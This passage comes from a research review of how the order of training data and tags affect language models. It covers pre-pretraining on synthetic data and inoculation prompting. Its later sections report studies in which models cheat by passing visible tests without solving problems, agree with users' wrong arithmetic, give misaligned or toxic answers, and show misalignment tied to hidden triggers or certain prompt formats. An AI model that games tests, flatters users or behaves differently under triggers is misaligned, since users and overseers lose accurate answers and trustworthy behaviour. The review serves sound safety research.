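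Granularity matters too, but it does not fully explain which tags help. The two-digit quality score, which has about 26 possible values, helped, whereas the 576 combinations of topic and format did not. The model can usually infer a page's topic from a few sentences, so a topic label may add little. Quality may take longer to recognise, especially when all the pages in the corpus are fairly good.

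The best way to provide plain text is unsettled. Gao and colleagues got slightly better results with a cooldown than with an even mixture, while Fan and colleagues got better results with the even mixture, by a wider margin. Cui and colleagues included plain text throughout training, but none from the labelled collections, and did not try a cooldown. If their model finished training on Crane documents without labels, it might keep some of its gains for users who type no tag. It might equally learn to reproduce the average quality of those documents, unless the developer used only the best ones for the last stage.

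## Synthetic data first in language model pretraining

In translation and text correction, a synthetic first stage worked best when it taught the same task as the natural stage after it. Some language model researchers have dropped that condition and train first on sequences that contain no language, such as strings of brackets, and then on ordinary text. They call the first stage pre-pretraining. A program can generate unlimited amounts of this data with little compute, and the data has no false statements or clumsy prose for the later stage to correct. Pre-pretraining is useful only if some of what the model learns from it carries over to text.

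### Brackets and cellular automata

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages.

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, one bracket type | `((()))` | Every bracket closes |
| Nested, many types | `([{}])` | The last bracket to open closes first |
| Shuffled, many types | `([{])}` | Every bracket closes, but pairs can cross |
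| Copy | `123123` | The second half repeats the first |

After `([{`, the nested language allows only one closing bracket, `}`. The shuffled language also allows `]` and `)`, so the model has to keep track of every open bracket. Sentences have similar long-distance links, for example between a subject and a verb several words later, and in Swiss German some of these links cross.

Hu and colleagues predicted that a useful language would have both such a hierarchy of links and a rule that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can learn in a way that generalizes to longer strings. By their analysis, the one-type and shuffled languages meet both conditions, the nested language with many types meets only the first, and copying meets neither.

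A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the current values of the cells around it. Take a ring of six cells and a rule that makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. From a single 1, the ring develops like this:

```
000100   001010   010001   001010
```

A model that has worked out the rule from the first few states can predict the next.

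Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible values per cell. A small neural network with random weights updated the cells. Each training sequence had its own network, and so its own rule, which the model had to infer. The researchers cut every grid into 2-by-2 patches, turned each patch into a token, and joined successive grids into one sequence. They kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to half their size, which removed grids that soon settled into a simple pattern.

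Automaton tokens don't correspond to words, so after the first stage Lee and colleagues reinitialized the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and the output layer before training on text. They kept only the layers in between.

### The favourable results

In their first experiments, Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on about 665 million tokens of web text. Training on about 30 million tokens of shuffled brackets beforehand lowered the loss on text more than any other artificial language did, and more than the same number of steps on additional web text. Longer bracket stages helped less and eventually did harm. The copy language did not help at any length, and random strings left the model worse off, so the benefit did not come from training on just any data first. Strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples but ignored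 the closing rule worked less well than real bracket strings.

With 1 billion parameters and 1.63 billion tokens of text, the model with a bracket stage reached the ordinary model's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, a saving of 33%. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same runs differed in final perplexity by only about 2%. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to many tokens of training. The text budget was also small for a model of this size, at less than two tokens per parameter.

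Lee and colleagues used more text and found larger gains. The table gives the perplexity of their 1.6-billion-parameter models on three kinds of text, averaged over four runs. Each first stage had 164 million tokens.

| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
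| Educational web text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

Training first on automaton data lowered perplexity on web text by 5.7% and did better than a first stage of natural text ten times as long. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, the improvement was about 6%, and the model without automaton data needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity.

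Results on reasoning tests were more modest. After fine-tuning, the share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a set of mixed reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts per question but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one. The gains on one programming test were not statistically significant.

Both groups traced the benefit to attention. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network between the stages, resetting the attention weights did the most damage. Attention heads are the units that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Hu and colleagues identified the half of these heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, the model worked better with only those heads than with a random half.

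Stern and colleagues describe two further studies from 2026 with favourable results. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues started training on tasks such as copying, sorting and retrieval, and reported gains in language modelling and in recalling information from the context. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested brackets and automata at larger scales and reported better benchmark scores, but did not claim a lower loss on text. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar reproduced the bracket result under its original conditions, but did not consistently find the gain with other model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

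### A change to the initial weights

In October 2026, Stern and colleagues published the most thorough test of pre-pretraining so far. They first repeated one of the automaton experiments, using a 400-million-parameter model, 164 million automaton tokens and about 9 billion tokens of web text. They found 5.4% lower perplexity, compared with the 8.6% that Lee and colleagues had reported, and attributed the difference to details of the model and data that they had to choose themselves.

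They then changed how the model's weights were randomly initialized. The original code drew the initial embeddings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights of the main layers from one with a standard deviation of 0.02. Using 0.02 for the embeddings as well improved the model with no synthetic stage by 9.0%, more than the synthetic stage had. It improved the automaton model by less, and the two models then performed equally well.

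One possible explanation is that large embeddings initially outweigh the small contributions of the other layers. If so, a synthetic stage would give those contributions time to grow before training on natural text begins, and smaller embeddings would solve the same problem without extra compute.

Lee and colleagues had tested whether better starting weights could explain their result. They tried a published method that sets the attention weights by formula, and another that copies simple statistics from an automaton-trained model. The first lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 17.81 and the second to 17.77, compared with 16.32 after automaton training. They do not report changing the scale of the embeddings, the setting that mattered in the later study.

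In their replication, Stern and colleagues did not search for the best amount of automaton data under the new initial weights or repeat the experiments at 1.6 or 3 billion parameters. The replication shows that the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, but not whether a retuned automaton stage could still help a well-initialised model of the size they tested. Their remaining experiments address this question with other models.

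### Extra compute for the synthetic stage

In the next experiment, Stern and colleagues added the synthetic stage without reducing the amount of natural text. They trained 336-million-parameter models on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion natural tokens. For each budget, they tried three ways of setting the initial weights and several amounts of synthetic data, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every combination.

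Models trained first on either brackets or automata beat the best model without a synthetic stage when there were 50 or 100 million natural tokens, but not when there were 1 billion. At 1 billion, the best initialization scheme scaled each layer's weights to its dimensions, and under it the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The synthetic stages still appeared to help under the other two schemes, so a researcher who tried only one of those would have reported a gain.

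The best amount of synthetic data also changed. With 50 million natural tokens, the best automaton stage had 500 million tokens, ten times the amount of natural text. With 1 billion natural tokens, the best bracket stage had 5 million, or 0.5% of the amount of natural text.

A model therefore does learn something useful for text from the bracket language, but it can learn the same thing from enough text. A budget of 50 to 100 million tokens is tiny for an English model but realistic for a language with little text online. However, Stern and colleagues tested only English, and Riazhskykh and colleagues got mixed results in other languages, so the gain may not transfer.

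### A fixed compute budget

Stern and colleagues ran a stricter test, fixing total compute and giving 0%, 1%, 5% or, in one setting, 10% of it to the first stage. They tried brackets, automata, computer code and an artificial corpus of their own. Its documents assign made-up values to made-up names and repeat the pairs later, so the model has to look back to find the right value.

When natural text was plentiful, they searched for the best model size at each budget. The scores below are in bits per byte, where lower is better. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen web text using the model's predictions.

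| First stage | Share of compute | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Other web text | 1% | 0.9799 | 0.9232 | 0.8729 |
| Automata | 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Brackets | 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Automata | 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets | 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Names and values | 5% | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |
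| Code | 5% | 0.9822 | 0.9270 | 0.8753 |

No synthetic stage beat natural text at any budget, though the differences are small. A rough calculation from the ordinary model's improvement between budgets suggests that a model with 5% less compute and no synthetic stage would score about 0.982, 0.926 and 0.876. The automaton and bracket models with a 5% stage did slightly worse than that at each budget, so by this estimate their synthetic stage did nothing to lower loss on text.

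Stern and colleagues also tested what happens when natural text is scarce, the situation that motivates much of the interest in synthetic data. They limited natural text to 100 million unique tokens and used 10¹⁸ operations, so the ordinary model trained on the same text repeatedly. It still outperformed every version with a synthetic stage. Judging from the models' size, however, it made only about three passes over the text, and earlier work that Stern and colleagues cite found that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen after dozens of passes, when repetition has stopped helping.

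In a third setting, an 881-million-parameter model was trained on 50 billion tokens, about twelve times the optimal number for its size under the training method used. Replacing the first 500 million tokens with brackets or automata did not improve the loss or the average score on 22 benchmarks. The average score was 0.263 without a synthetic stage, 0.264 with automata and 0.262 with brackets.

A few benchmark averages were higher with the synthetic stages. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, the average over the 22 benchmarks rose from 0.088 to 0.108 with the corpus of names and values and to 0.104 with code. But a first stage of other web text reached 0.106, so the artificial data was probably not the reason. When text was scarce, the names-and-values corpus raised accuracy on a grammar test from 72.1% to 73.1%. Scores on individual tasks rose and fell without a clear pattern.

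The natural-text control also affects how to read the earlier studies. Training usually restarts between the two stages, which begins a new learning-rate schedule and clears the running averages that the optimizer uses to guide each update. When Stern and colleagues restarted training between two stages of natural text, the final loss got worse, so they let this control run without a break. Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had restarted theirs, which put natural text at a disadvantage and may explain part of the surprising result that automata beat ten times as much natural text.

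### Forgetting the first stage

Stern and colleagues suspected that the model loses what it learns in the synthetic stage. They could not check this in most of their experiments because, like Lee and colleagues, they replaced the embeddings and output layer between the stages, and the new ones had no entries for the synthetic tokens. To test this, they gave the model a single vocabulary that covered both kinds of data, used 5% of a larger training budget on automata, brackets or code, and measured the loss on that data throughout training.

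The model learned each kind of synthetic sequence during the first stage and began to lose the skill as soon as training switched to text. When the researchers instead made the same data 5% of every batch, the model kept improving on it until the end of training. Interleaving also gave somewhat better results on web text than the two-stage schedule, though the improvement was not significant for every kind of data. The researchers had not tuned the interleaved runs, so the benefit could be larger with tuning.

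Forgetting how to close brackets need not matter, because in the quadratic model of ordering, training on natural data removes only what conflicts with it, and automaton tokens are of little use in modeling language. Stern and colleagues answer this objection with the code runs. The loss on code also rose, even though comments and variable names in code contain ordinary words, so the text stage kept training much of the same vocabulary.

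This evidence is still indirect. A model can get worse at writing code while keeping a general mechanism that it first learned from code, and Hu and colleagues' experiment with attention heads suggests that something does survive. Perhaps the natural text would have taught the surviving part anyway, which would be consistent with a gain at 50 million natural tokens and none at 1 billion.

### How far the negative result reaches

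Stern and colleagues give several limits. Above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, they could run only a reduced search for the best training settings, although it was the same for models with and without a synthetic stage. With plentiful text, they tested shares of 1% and 5% but none between or below. Their tokenizer, model design and text differed from those of the earlier studies, and the tokenizer alone can change the effect. Bits per byte also makes differences look smaller than perplexity does. All their models had under 1 billion parameters. They fitted a trend to each method across the three budgets and found no sign that any synthetic stage would overtake natural text at larger budgets, but three budgets are few to extrapolate from.

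Resetting the embeddings limits the comparison with translation, where much of the benefit of ordering depended on the stages sharing a vocabulary. Data generated from brackets and automata cannot teach a model anything about words. The negative result therefore applies to synthetic data unlike the target, and provides little evidence about synthetic text in the same language as the target.

### Machine-written prose

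Machine-written prose contains grammar, facts and style, so a model can learn from it much of what it learns from natural text. The simplest way to use it is to shuffle it with natural text in suitable proportions, so an ordering is worth using only if it trains a better model than the shuffled mix does.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens to find good proportions of synthetic and natural data. The natural data was unfiltered web text. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, formal English; web pages rewritten as questions and answers; and new textbook chapters based on keywords from the web. The researchers measured the loss on 14 varied collections of English text and on Wikipedia articles.

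Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the original web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Mixing either with web text worked much better. With one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text, a model given a large data budget reached the same loss five to ten times faster than on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with one third textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

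*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares synthetic data with filtered web text, which is a harder baseline to beat than unfiltered web text. It trained 1.2-billion-parameter models for 21 billion tokens on equal parts of rewritten web text and high-quality web text. When the rewriting turned pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions, the average score over 12 benchmarks was 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the best filtered web collection and 11.8 for the high-quality web text alone. A 1-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, and using a 27-billion-parameter model instead did not improve the results.

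Kang and colleagues shuffled all their mixtures, and neither study tried synthetic prose first and natural prose last. The findings suggest that this order would be hard to make work, because the first stage would use text that is no better than web text on its own, and the large gains appeared only when the model saw both kinds together. It may be enough for the model to see both at some point in training, or it may need them side by side. The results on pre-pretraining and translation are poor substitutes for a direct comparison, because pre-pretraining uses data much less like the target and translation has a separate source and target.

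### The best data last

Developers of large open models do order their training data, but mainly by quality rather than origin. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) summarises reports that the developers of Llama 3 changed the data mixture during training, that OLMo 2 had a long first stage followed by a shorter one with a larger share of high-quality sources, and that Olmo 3 added a further stage for long documents. Trinity Large, which was trained on trillions of synthetic tokens, changed its mixture on the same principle.

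The late material can itself be synthetic. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 Meta report that describes a separate stage of synthetic reasoning data after the initial pretraining, the reverse of synthetic-to-natural ordering. For a developer who wants a model to write out solutions to problems, machine-written solutions may well be the most suitable data available. That would be a reason to put them last, just as someone training a translation model has reason to end on human translations.

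These recipes are weak evidence that order itself matters. A late stage rich in good data changes how often the model trains on that data as well as when. Adding the good data to a shuffled mixture from the start might have produced any improvement just as well.

The falling learning rate, the subject of *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, is a further complication because it shrinks the effect of whatever data comes last. A test that reorders the data but keeps a schedule designed for shuffled text can therefore make ordering look less useful than it is. A fair comparison would require tuning the schedule separately for each order.

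### Changing the order and nothing else

Two studies of natural text come closer to isolating the effect of order. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) kept the learning rate constant, so decay could not weaken the effect of the last examples. They sorted 10 billion tokens of web text from easy to hard by each of six measures and trained one 500-million-parameter model on each version. For five of the six measures, the sorted model was ahead of a model trained on shuffled text on eight benchmarks until about 4 billion tokens, but most of the lead was gone by the end of training.

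Sorting by vocabulary variety kept an advantage over shuffled training, with a best score 1.8% higher. Sorting by perplexity, which puts the least predictable text last, started well but then lost its early advantage. The researchers suspect that much of that final text was noise, so ending on bad data can apparently cancel early gains.

The same study also used the sorted data as a warm-up before a longer period of random order, which more closely resembles a synthetic-first schedule. This raised scores by up to 3.5%. The experiments used only natural text, so the early stage was easier than the later one but used the same kind of data.

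Elgaar and Amiri separated order from selection more strictly and trained for much longer. They cut a large mixed corpus into blocks of 2,048 tokens and gave every model the same blocks, varying only their order. One order was random, and the others went from low to high by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on up to 300 billion tokens in each order, and a model with 1 billion parameters in random order and by verb variety.

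Sorting the data made updates less noisy in the smallest models and, in models of up to 160 million parameters, kept the output layer from deteriorating late in training. As a result, some benchmark scores held up better. A small model trained in the reverse order, from high to low verb variety, lost much of the gain. At 410 million parameters, the differences in stability were smaller.

Order alone can therefore have an effect, but the effect shrank as the models grew. The sorting also changed more than difficulty. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, moved much of the computer code to the beginning and a large part of the general web text to the end, so the models also trained on a sequence of topics. Elgaar and Amiri used the same training settings for every order, which rules out settings as a cause of the differences but may have reduced the benefit of ordering.

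### A counterexample from relational databases

The clearest case in which separate stages beat a shuffled mixture comes from a model for relational databases, not a language model. These databases store information in linked tables, such as customers, orders and products. Abolhasani and Ganapathy (2026), in *Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations*, trained a network to summarise a row together with the rows linked to it. They then froze the network and passed its summaries to a second frozen model, which predicted labels from about 1,000 examples. The tasks were real, such as predicting which customers would leave.

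The researchers used two synthetic collections and a set of real databases. One synthetic collection contained 500 databases that all copied the layout of a real sales database, and the other contained 9,143 databases with varied layouts. The researchers trained on some groups of real tasks and tested on the others, then swapped the groups, which gave one test set of ten tasks and one of six. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, and each is an average of five runs.

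| Pretraining data | Ten tasks | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real, then fixed layout, then varied layouts | 0.672 | 0.655 |
| Fixed layout, then varied layouts | 0.646 | 0.652 |
| Real only | 0.634 | 0.622 |
| All three, shuffled | 0.628 | 0.631 |
| Both synthetic collections, shuffled | 0.627 | 0.625 |

Training in stages beat shuffling in every comparison, and the best models started with real data and finished on synthetic data. Abolhasani and Ganapathy suggest that training on a few real databases makes the network too specific to their layouts, and that training on varied synthetic databases then makes it more general again. Web text is already varied, which may be why the language model results favor the opposite order.

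The comparison is uneven. The shuffled runs used only 1,400 of the 9,143 databases with varied layouts. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *From Synthetic Databases to Relational Representations* (Abolhasani and Ganapathy, 2026), contradicts this by describing the shuffled runs as using exactly the same data. It reports the same classification scores, so it is not independent confirmation. Each stage could also run for up to 100,000 steps, so a model with three stages could train for up to three times as long as one with a single shuffled stage. Some of its lead may come from the additional training.

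The researchers also did not try synthetic data first and real data last, which they list as future work. Their experiments show that synthetic data can come last without doing harm when it is more varied than the real data, but they do not show that this order is better than the reverse.

The follow-up adds eight tasks in which the model predicts a number instead of a category. Order mattered much less on these tasks. In single runs, the synthetic stages in sequence scored −1.338 and the shuffled version scored −1.368. Higher is better, and always predicting the average would score −1. Giving the second model the raw row, without any pretrained network, scored better than both, at −1.240.

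## Tags that mark undesired behaviour in training data

Some training examples are poor because they show undesired behaviour, such as insulting someone, giving out a phone number or cheating on a test. A tag can mark this behaviour, just as a provenance tag marks a text's source, so that a model can learn what harmful or dishonest text looks like without producing it by default.

### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

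In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested their "good" and "bad" tokens on three kinds of undesired text: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's style guide. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, then generated 4,096 samples from each model, starting each sample from the "good" token.

The average toxicity score of the samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with the tokens. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the samples, so any kind of toxicity it consistently misses would not show up in the scores. The researchers also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output and improve them over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models stayed up to ten times better than ordinary ones, but their output still got worse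 over the rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

The effect on capability depended on the task. The tagged models did slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. They did worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where filtering out the bad code worked at least as well as tagging it. But when capability was measured by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger model, filtering reduced it more than any other method, for both code and personal information.

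Tagging from the start worked better than tagging late. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half.

All these results depend on starting generation from the "good" token. Gao and colleagues started from Wikipedia's address, which lowered toxicity even in a model trained without addresses, though by less than in the one trained with them.

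Google used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a language model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues describe the results as good, even though only a fraction of the pretraining data carried the tokens. Missing details make it hard to learn more from this case. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers document their training data, notes that Google identified toxic text with an automatic tool but did not state the threshold or the length of text the tool scored, and gave too little detail about the tokens.

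### A tag that the model predicts

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a reserved token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in every unsafe passage and never in safe text. The tokens made up 5% of each unsafe passage, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

Nobody supplies this tag at inference. Instead, the program that generates text uses the model's own prediction of the tag as a warning:

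1. Extend each candidate answer by one token, in several ways.
2. For each result, compute the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probability.
4. Keep the most likely of the rest and repeat.

The method needs a model that predicts tags, which is what developers who mask their tags try to avoid.

The tag was one of several changes to the data. The researchers also had a language model rewrite unsafe pages with explanations of the harm, write refusals of harmful requests, and turn those refusals into moral lessons. After safety training, they fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and then measured the share of harmful requests it fulfilled.

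| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With the harmfulness tag as well | about 8% |

Removing all unsafe text made the model easier to misuse, which supports keeping such text in some form.

Maini and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining with the tag added only during later fine-tuning. That model fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests, and they conclude that the tag has to be present from the start. However, ordinary pretraining apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. If so, the late tag lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and the early tag lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Most of the difference between the two models would then come from the other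 data.

### Instructions instead of tokens

Inoculation prompting replaces the reserved token with an instruction that the model can already follow. The developer adds a request for the undesired trait to the training examples that show it, trains as usual, and leaves the request out at inference.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both traits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

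The researchers attribute this effect to the instruction making the trait less surprising. For a choice between two options, a training step pushes the model towards the observed option in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 normally and 0.95 when told to. The push towards Spanish is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays about the same.

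The Spanish experiment differs from tagged back-translation, where natural pairs show the model what to do when the tag is absent. Every example in the experiment carried the instruction, so the training data did not show how to behave without it, and the result depended on the model retaining its earlier behaviour.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three data sets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in each of three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had undergone pretraining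 designed to improve alignment.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same main title, tested whether models still learn the useful part of the data. One of its four data sets consisted entirely of programs that pass the visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions tried, a model trained on these programs solved more problems correctly than it had before training, presumably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

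Training on the other data sets led a model to rate restaurant reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, agree with users about arithmetic, and write toxic replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced each undesired behaviour, mostly with little loss of ability.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the arithmetic test of sycophancy to block shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. Less agreement on arithmetic is therefore not necessarily an improvement, because a user with a wrong answer needs a correction.

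### When the wording decides the outcome

Both groups found instructions that looked much alike but had very different effects.

| Undesired behaviour | Worked | Worked poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from insecure code | A note that the model's code often has a subtle error | A near copy that mentions only that users ask for code |
| Misalignment from insecure code | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | An arbitrary token |
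| Misalignment after a secret trigger | "Evil", but only when the prompt contains an unusual token | "Evil", with no mention of a token |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | "Respond as if the above solution is correct" |
| Toxic replies | A request for a very mean and disrespectful reply | A request for a reply that will trigger a moderation system |

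In the third row, the developer does not need to know the secret trigger or which examples contain it. The instruction has to name the trait the developer wants to reduce. In the arithmetic experiment, instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement.

Wichers and colleagues proposed choosing an instruction by testing how strongly each one brings out the behaviour before training. This strength correlated with inoculation's success at 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on programming problems, yet inoculation still worked, which is a problem for the explanation based on surprise.

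Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning more directly by first training a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". The Bob instruction then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a plain request for Spanish, but the Alice instruction had a weaker effect on capitals. A token with no meaning can therefore become an inoculation prompt if earlier training links it to the trait, but this doesn't work reliably.

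Precise wording may matter less in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the study by Wichers and colleagues, points out that the study's best instructions describe the exact form of cheating, which requires the developer to know how the model will cheat. Anthropic, however, got good results in reinforcement learning with general instructions. This is probably because answers a model writes under an instruction are unsurprising under that instruction, whatever its wording.

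### Undesired behaviour that returns

An inoculated model can still show the trait on request. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more willing to follow requests for the undesired behaviour. Similarly, in the translation experiments, adding the tag to a test sentence brought back features of the synthetic data. The trait can also return without being requested, which is a more serious problem.

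In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using the "malicious, evil" instruction as an inoculation. The model then gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Another experiment used training data that leads a model to identify as Hitler when a question has a certain format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model trained without inoculation named Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. Inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs, and four of those models never gave the name. With the inoculation prompt present, however, the rate was close to 100%. The trait also returned in some models under "When roleplaying, be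 funny!", at rates of up to 90%, while others never named Hitler under that prompt. It returned even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only very similar prompts brought the trait back, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

Training on a model's own answers reduced this kind of leakage. The researchers had models give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on those answers. With the same prompt at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across several versions of the data, leakage was greater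 when the answers were less probable under the model being trained, consistent with the explanation based on surprise. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

Leakage of this kind can happen without an added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, without marking either. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The format had become an accidental tag because it resembled the harmful examples and not the harmless ones.

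In the same study, the researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Under the Python prompt, 0.41% of the model's answers were misaligned, a far lower rate than for the mixtures. The researchers did not set out to compare the two methods, and the amounts of data differed, but the result suggests that ending on good data removes much of the behaviour that mixing only hides. Some of the behaviour remained, since the original model gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

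### Desired traits lost with the undesired ones

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from using different prompts in training and testing. If every training example starts with the same sentence, the model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, including the traits the developer wants.

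They repeated and extended seven published experiments, adding prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In several experiments, an irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed what the model had learned. Using one standard system prompt in training and a different one at test time also reduced emergent misalignment. But in the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts strengthened both habits.

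The fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the desired trait along with the undesired one. When the training answers were both playful and in French, a fixed request for playfulness also made the model less likely to answer in French. Replacing the request with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. In most of the other experiments, rephrasing brought back much more of the undesired trait.

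Riché and Warncke trained one model per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But their results conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, whose near copy and arbitrary token did not reduce emergent misalignment. The study of three 6.9-billion-parameter models also found that relevant instructions protected better than irrelevant ones. A prompt's meaning therefore seems to matter in addition to the change of prompt itself, but its share of the effect varies between experiments, and Riché and Warncke could not measure it. Inoculation results are hard to interpret without an irrelevant prompt as a control.

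### Clean examples with ordinary prompts

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes stratified inoculation prompting as a remedy for both problems. The method is meant for data in which most examples show a desired and an undesired trait together, so filtering would leave very little.

1. Identify a small set of examples that almost certainly do not show the undesired trait. In the main experiments, this was 5% of the data.
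2. Repeat these clean examples until they fill 25% of training, without making training longer.
3. Pair them with varied prompts that do not request the undesired trait. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and some forbid the trait.
4. Give all other examples the same inoculation prompt.

This restores the contrast in tagged back-translation, because the model is now trained on examples of what to do when the request is absent. The varied prompts also train it to produce the same good behaviour in many different contexts.

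The researchers tested six combinations of model and traits three times each, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One combination paired French with capital letters, and another paired structured advice on decisions with dangerous medical advice. The stratified method leaked less than standard inoculation in all six and kept more of the desired trait on average. In the three combinations with harmful advice, it also produced less emergent misalignment. It still leaked more than training on a full set of clean examples, which a developer in this situation would not have.

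Repeating the clean examples and changing their prompts both contributed to the stratified method's improvement. Standard inoculation also improved when the clean examples were repeated as often, but the stratified method was still better. Repeating the 5% set of clean examples reduced leakage about as much as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition, and even a 1% set helped.

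Leakage rose substantially when bad examples were misclassified as clean, but changed little when clean examples received the inoculation prompt. A developer should therefore give doubtful examples the prompt too. The errors in this experiment were random, but a real classifier might consistently miss subtle bad examples, which could do more harm.

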